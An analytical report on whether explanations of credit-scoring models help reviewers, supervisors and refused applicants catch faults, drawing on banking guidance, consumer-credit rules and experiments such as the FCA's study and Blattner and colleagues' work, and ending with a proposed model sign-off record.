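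The effect probably runs in the same direction for credit reviewers, because someone who has approved thirty sound models in a row will tend to expect another. Its size may differ, because they spend days on a model rather than seconds on a picture. Suppose that in normal work the constructed reviewer becomes more lenient and rejects only 5% of sound models. With the same $d'$ of 1.03, she would reject about 27% of faulty ones instead of 40%. A model she approved would then have a 16% chance of being faulty, only slightly below the 20% chance before her review.

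Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. A reviewer who keeps hearing that her approvals were fine may likewise become more reluctant to report a problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an earlier attempt at a remedy, in which short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare targets but also caused more false alarms.

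The most realistic test is to slip an occasional faulty model into routine review. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when, and someone has to make sure that the planted model can never go live. This test yields perhaps two or three results per reviewer per year, so a lender would also need the larger announced test. If reviewers catch clearly fewer faults in routine work than in the announced test, the lender should use the lower rate when it calculates what an approval is worth. The lender should not expect planted models to make reviewers more alert as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

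## What explanations can contribute to the oversight of automated lending

Reviewers inside a lender use explanations when deciding whether to approve a credit model. Supervisors can ask for explanations when examining the lender, and refused applicants receive them, usually as a few lines in a letter. The rules for these checks differ, and an explanation that helps with one may be of little use for another.

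### Approval inside the lender

For American banks, the main text on approving models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. It covers all bank models, including credit models built from boosted trees, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

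The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The agencies mention explanations only once, when they discuss how a validator should judge whether a model's design makes sense. The validator can examine the underlying theory of some models, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They don't say which measures to use, how accurate an explanation has to be, or what a validator should conclude from one.

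American banks previously had more guidance on explainability. In a 2021 handbook, cited in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), the OCC told banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, withdrew that handbook, along with guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

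The new guidance is much more useful on testing, where it recommends two steps that explanations can't replace. The first is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. It should be part of validation, which should generally come before a model's first use. It would catch the wrong overall default level in the constructed credit model, where the attributions looked normal. The second is further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, as the constructed lender does when it moves from branch customers to a price-comparison website.

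The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A reviewer can have all three and still miss most faults. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies make internal audit responsible for evaluating whether a bank's model reviews are rigorous and effective. Planting faults in a model to test whether reviewers find them would give auditors direct evidence of how effective the reviews are, and nothing in the guidance prevents such a test.

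One limit of the guidance that matters especially in lending is that the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. An error that makes the lender refuse profitable customers clearly counts, but a proxy for ethnicity may cost the lender very little unless somebody sues.

The agencies also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. If a bank scores applicants with boosted trees and uses a language model to write up the reasons, the guidance covers the score but not the write-up. The bank should still check the write-up, because a committee may well read only that.

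The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, addresses explanations more directly in its 2023 principles. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, the principles define explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treat a lack of it as one source of complexity. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, which leads to more frequent and intensive checks.

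More testing is a reasonable response to a model that nobody can explain, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that such rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. But a lender could add a SHAP chart, declare the model explainable, and get a lower risk rating and fewer tests. The rating should therefore fall only if the lender has shown that the chart is accurate and that its reviewers can use it to find faults in the model.

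### Examination by a supervisor

A supervisor knows less about a credit model than the lender's own validator does, and has many lenders to examine. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, consider what supervisors should do when a model is too complex to explain fully. They accept that explanations can mislead and that there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. When a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the best available answer may be "yes, to a certain extent".

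Their main proposal is to let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the supervisor's standard for explanations if the model clearly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its output, and be ready to stop using it quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the types of loan involved or set a minimum for the result.

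The strength of most of these safeguards is that they work even if no one understands the model. Human oversight, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also list, is a weaker substitute, because the experiments with single cases suggest that people are unlikely to catch the model's errors.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should insist on simple models or allow complex ones and regulate them through simple explanations. They treat this as a delegation problem, in which a lender builds the model and a regulator with somewhat different aims sets the rules. The regulator can't take in the whole model and sees only a summary, such as a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs. She can require the coefficients in this summary to have particular values, and the lender then chooses the rest of the model to serve its own aims.

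Let $f$ be the prediction that the lender would choose freely and $f^{R}$ the one that the regulator would prefer. Suppose that both populations of applicants are the same and that errors count by their square. Blattner and colleagues prove that allowing complex models is better for the regulator when

$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-f^{R}(x)-x_E'\beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^{R}(x)-x_M'\beta)^2\bigr],$$

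where $x_E$ contains the inputs in the explanation and $x_M$ the inputs that a simple model would be allowed to use. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the explanation fails to capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred prediction that a simple model fails to capture.

One of their examples has two inputs, a past default and a home-equity credit line. With invented numbers, it shows why the choice of explanation matters. Half of applicants have a past default and 30% have a credit line, independently of each other. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points. The lender cares about average years, when a credit line raises the chance of repayment by 10 points. The regulator worries about recessions, when a credit line lowers it by 10 points. The explanation,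 like the simple model, can include only one input.

| Rule | Average squared gap from the regulator's preferred prediction |
|---|---|
| Simple model that uses past default only | 21 |
| Complex model, with an explanation covering past default | 84 |
| Complex model, with an explanation covering the credit line | 0 |

The simple model leaves out a 10-point effect, so the average squared gap is 10² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21. If the explanation covers past default, the lender keeps its own view of the credit line, which is 20 points from the regulator's, and the average squared gap is 20² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 84. If the explanation covers the credit line, the regulator can correct the only thing the two disagree about.

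A standard explanation would have covered past default, because past default varies more among applicants and accounts for more of the model's predictions. The paper argues more generally that explanations summarising a model's average behaviour are usually not the best for oversight, and that a regulator should ask for one that targets her particular concern. If that is unequal approval rates, the explanation should cover the inputs that best predict group membership rather than those that best predict default. The constructed model's ranking illustrates the same problem, since district has only a small bar.

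Blattner and colleagues tested the argument on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 variables to predict default within two years, and they estimated each person's minority status from name and location. The table shows how much more likely the model was to approve non-minority applicants under each rule.

| Rule | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
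|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 |
| Simple linear model | 3.5 |
| Complex model, standard explanation | 0.9 |
| Complex model, explanation targeted at group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple model also predicted default considerably worse than the regulated complex models. Requiring a readable model would therefore have hurt the lender without helping minority applicants much. In Alcarva's portfolio, by contrast, the more complex model produced more unequal results.

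The study uses real credit data, but no person in it reads an explanation. The regulator sets numerical limits, the software calculates the explanation correctly, and the lender obeys the limits. The regulator also knows how the inputs truly relate to repayment, at least in the main version of the theory. The results therefore support using explanations to set enforceable limits on a model, but they don't show that a supervisor who looks at a chart will notice what is wrong.

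Blattner and colleagues also consider punishing lenders for bad outcomes instead. But outcomes are known late, and a regulator who sees many defaults can't easily tell whether the cause was a bad model or a bad year. That is a good reason to check a model before launch, though the check could equally be a direct test. A supervisor worried about unequal approvals can compare the model's approval rates across groups on past applications, provided she has data on group membership, which the targeted explanation also requires.

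American federal law now gives lenders less reason to make this comparison. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026. Disparate impact means that a policy unintentionally hurts a protected group. The law firm adds that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the law. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that many state laws still recognise disparate impact, so a lender that operates nationally can't safely stop testing for it.

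### Challenge by the applicant

Regulation B requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell them they can ask for those reasons. In a 2022 circular quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB warned lenders that they could not excuse a failure to comply by saying that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

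The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents at once because the bureau no longer wanted to issue guidance, and it does not dispute their content. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* does not list notices of refusal among the subjects of the 2026 amendments. Lenders must therefore still give applicants specific reasons, but with less official advice on how to derive them from a complex model.

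Attributions can supply reasons for a lending decision if they are accurate, though the choice of reference applicant can change which reasons rank first. But a list of reasons mainly helps an applicant who knows that one of the facts is wrong, and gives her very little basis for disputing the model itself.

European law goes further by adding human review. The EU's general data protection law already limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers more specific rights when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing, give their own view, and have a person review the assessment and the decision.

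A loan officer who reviews a refusal may confirm it if he sees only the same score, chart and reason codes as before. For the review to be useful, he needs information that the model didn't use and the authority to reach a different decision.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, companies will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. But someone can know about automation bias and still give in to it. A lender would learn more by giving its officers some applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct than by checking that they are aware of the bias. The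 duty also may not cover ordinary scorecards, because it is unsettled whether logistic regression counts as AI.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, has tested how well applicants can use explanations to judge lending decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults online and randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation. Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card, then accepted or challenged each of five decisions by the lender. They earned money for correct answers and had been told that the algorithm could make mistakes.

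One kind of explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, next to the average for past applicants. Another listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. A third combined the two, but only for the inputs used. The last added the exact decision rule. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the example of a rule that accepted an applicant with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

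The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly. Some figures come from rounded differences, so they may be off by one percentage point.

| Decision | All available data | Inputs used | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal because of a wrong entry in the data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
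| Refusal that relied too much on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant inputs | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly everyone spotted the wrong data entry, a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. Far fewer challenged refusals in which the data were right but the algorithm's logic was poor, and explanations of that logic made people less likely to challenge them. The effect of showing the decision rule is the clearest, because the last two groups differed only in whether they saw it. Showing the rule lowered correct judgements by 12 points when the algorithm relied too much on one input and by 5 points when it ignored relevant ones.

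Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it, rather than whether the rule was any good. This fits the results, but they did not test it. A simpler possibility for the other comparisons is that the list of all data helped because it displayed the evidence that the algorithm had overlooked. In one of the wrong refusals, the applicant earned £280,000 a year. People who saw all the data could compare this with an average of about £43,000, while the other groups saw the income in the applicant's profile without the average.

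The right answer is also debatable for the two errors of logic. Belton and colleagues labelled those refusals wrong according to their own simplified model of missed payments, but a real lender might reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt collection account despite a high income. If so, the people who accepted that refusal were not clearly worse judges.

Acceptance of the correct refusal hardly changed, which suggests that the explanations did not simply make people accept every decision. But the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her credit limit, so her case may have been too easy to reveal a general shift toward acceptance.

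About 84% of participants in the groups that saw how the algorithm worked correctly named its most important input, compared with 67% in the other groups. They were also more confident, but they challenged fewer of the doubtful refusals. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can compare kinds of explanation but cannot show that explanations do harm. Its participants were also consumers judging single decisions. However, it is the largest experiment on this question to use credit decisions, and its results match those for case reviewers, who became more confident but not more accurate.

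The FCA has no rule that deals directly with explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need to make informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test their communications. A lender could therefore test its refusal letters as Belton and colleagues did, by putting errors into some of them and counting how many readers object.

### Whether explanation requirements discipline lenders

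Supporters of explanation requirements can argue that the requirements improve lenders' behaviour even if nobody learns much from the explanations. A lender that must give specific reasons has to find out what its model does. It will hesitate to buy a model from a supplier who won't reveal how it works, and its developers will remove inputs they would be embarrassed to defend. This pressure is useful because lenders may not fully understand the models they buy. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, owing to models from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

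Critics can reply that requiring reviewers to inspect a model's explanations before approving it makes the approval look better supported than it is. The file contains an explanation and a reviewer's signed statement that it seemed reasonable. These records don't show that the model is sound, but they make the approval harder to question later, because the lender did everything the rules required.

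The experiments support the critics' view of what happens when people merely look at explanations. The best evidence for the other position is the credit-card study by Blattner and colleagues, where the explanation worked because it committed the lender to particular numbers, which a requirement to produce a chart does not do.

How useful an explanation is for oversight depends largely on whether it makes a claim that could turn out to be false. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim that "missed payments raise the predicted risk of every applicant" by changing that input in each file and looking for exceptions. The claim that "the model's main drivers are intuitive" can't be tested this way, because it will be true of any model whose drivers somebody can make sound plausible. Supervisors could get most of the discipline that explanations offer, and avoid much of the false confidence,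 by asking lenders for testable claims and checking a few without warning.

### What a sign-off record should contain

The record of a credit model's approval should give, for each claim that the decision depends on, the evidence for the claim, the test that could have refuted it, and the result. The committee has to decide what result would refute a claim before anyone runs the test, because otherwise it can easily lower its standard to accept a disappointing result.

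The following extract is for the constructed credit model, with invented limits and an invented result for the comparison of groups.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Test, and the result that would refute the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks match default rates | Accuracy tables | Calibration: average prediction more than 1 point from the observed rate | False: predictions are about twice the observed 6% |
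| The lender knows every input when it scores an applicant | Feature ranking, list of inputs | Timestamps: any value entered after the application | False: staff enter account reviews later |
| Risk falls steadily as income rises | Income curve | Retraining with an indicator for missing income: a change in the curve's shape | False: the spike at €32,000 disappears |
| Good borrowers have similar chances in every group | Reason codes that don't mention ethnicity | Approval rates among past borrowers who repaid: a gap of more than 5 points | False: the gap is 9 points |
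| The model suits website customers | Results for branch customers | Small pilot: default rates outside the predicted range | Not yet tested |
| The validator would catch at least 70% of serious faults | Her own confidence | Planted faults: a hit rate clearly below 70% | False: she caught 4 of 10 |

Explanations appear mostly in the second column, where they are useful because they suggest claims to test, as the spike in the income curve does. The reason codes are almost irrelevant to the comparison of groups, and writing them next to the test makes this obvious.

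The claim about website customers has no result yet because none of their loans has matured. A committee will often face such gaps, and it can still approve the model for a limited purpose, such as a pilot with a cap on total lending. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow for something similar when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, and they advise the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to consider limiting its use. The committee should record the limits it sets and when the missing result is due.

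Each entry should also state who ran the test and on which exact version of the model. An independent validator should repeat at least the most important tests that the developer ran. If the evidence includes an explanation, the entry should give the method, its settings and the background population, so that someone else can reproduce the chart. The record should also include the reasons of any reviewers who disagreed with the decision, since an objection that the committee overruled may be the first thing worth checking if defaults rise.

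The record should include the validator's estimate of the probability that the model is fit for use, so that the lender can later compare it with how the model performs. After a few years, the lender can also count how often an explanation led a reviewer to run a test that found a fault. If this almost never happens, reviewers would do better to run direct tests.

Finally, the record should name the results that would end the model's approval. For the hypothetical lender, one might be a twelve-month default rate above 9% among borrowers whose average predicted risk was 6%. If the committee sets that figure at the start, it won't have to argue about it later, when the model is making money and the people who approved it have a reason to delay withdrawing it.
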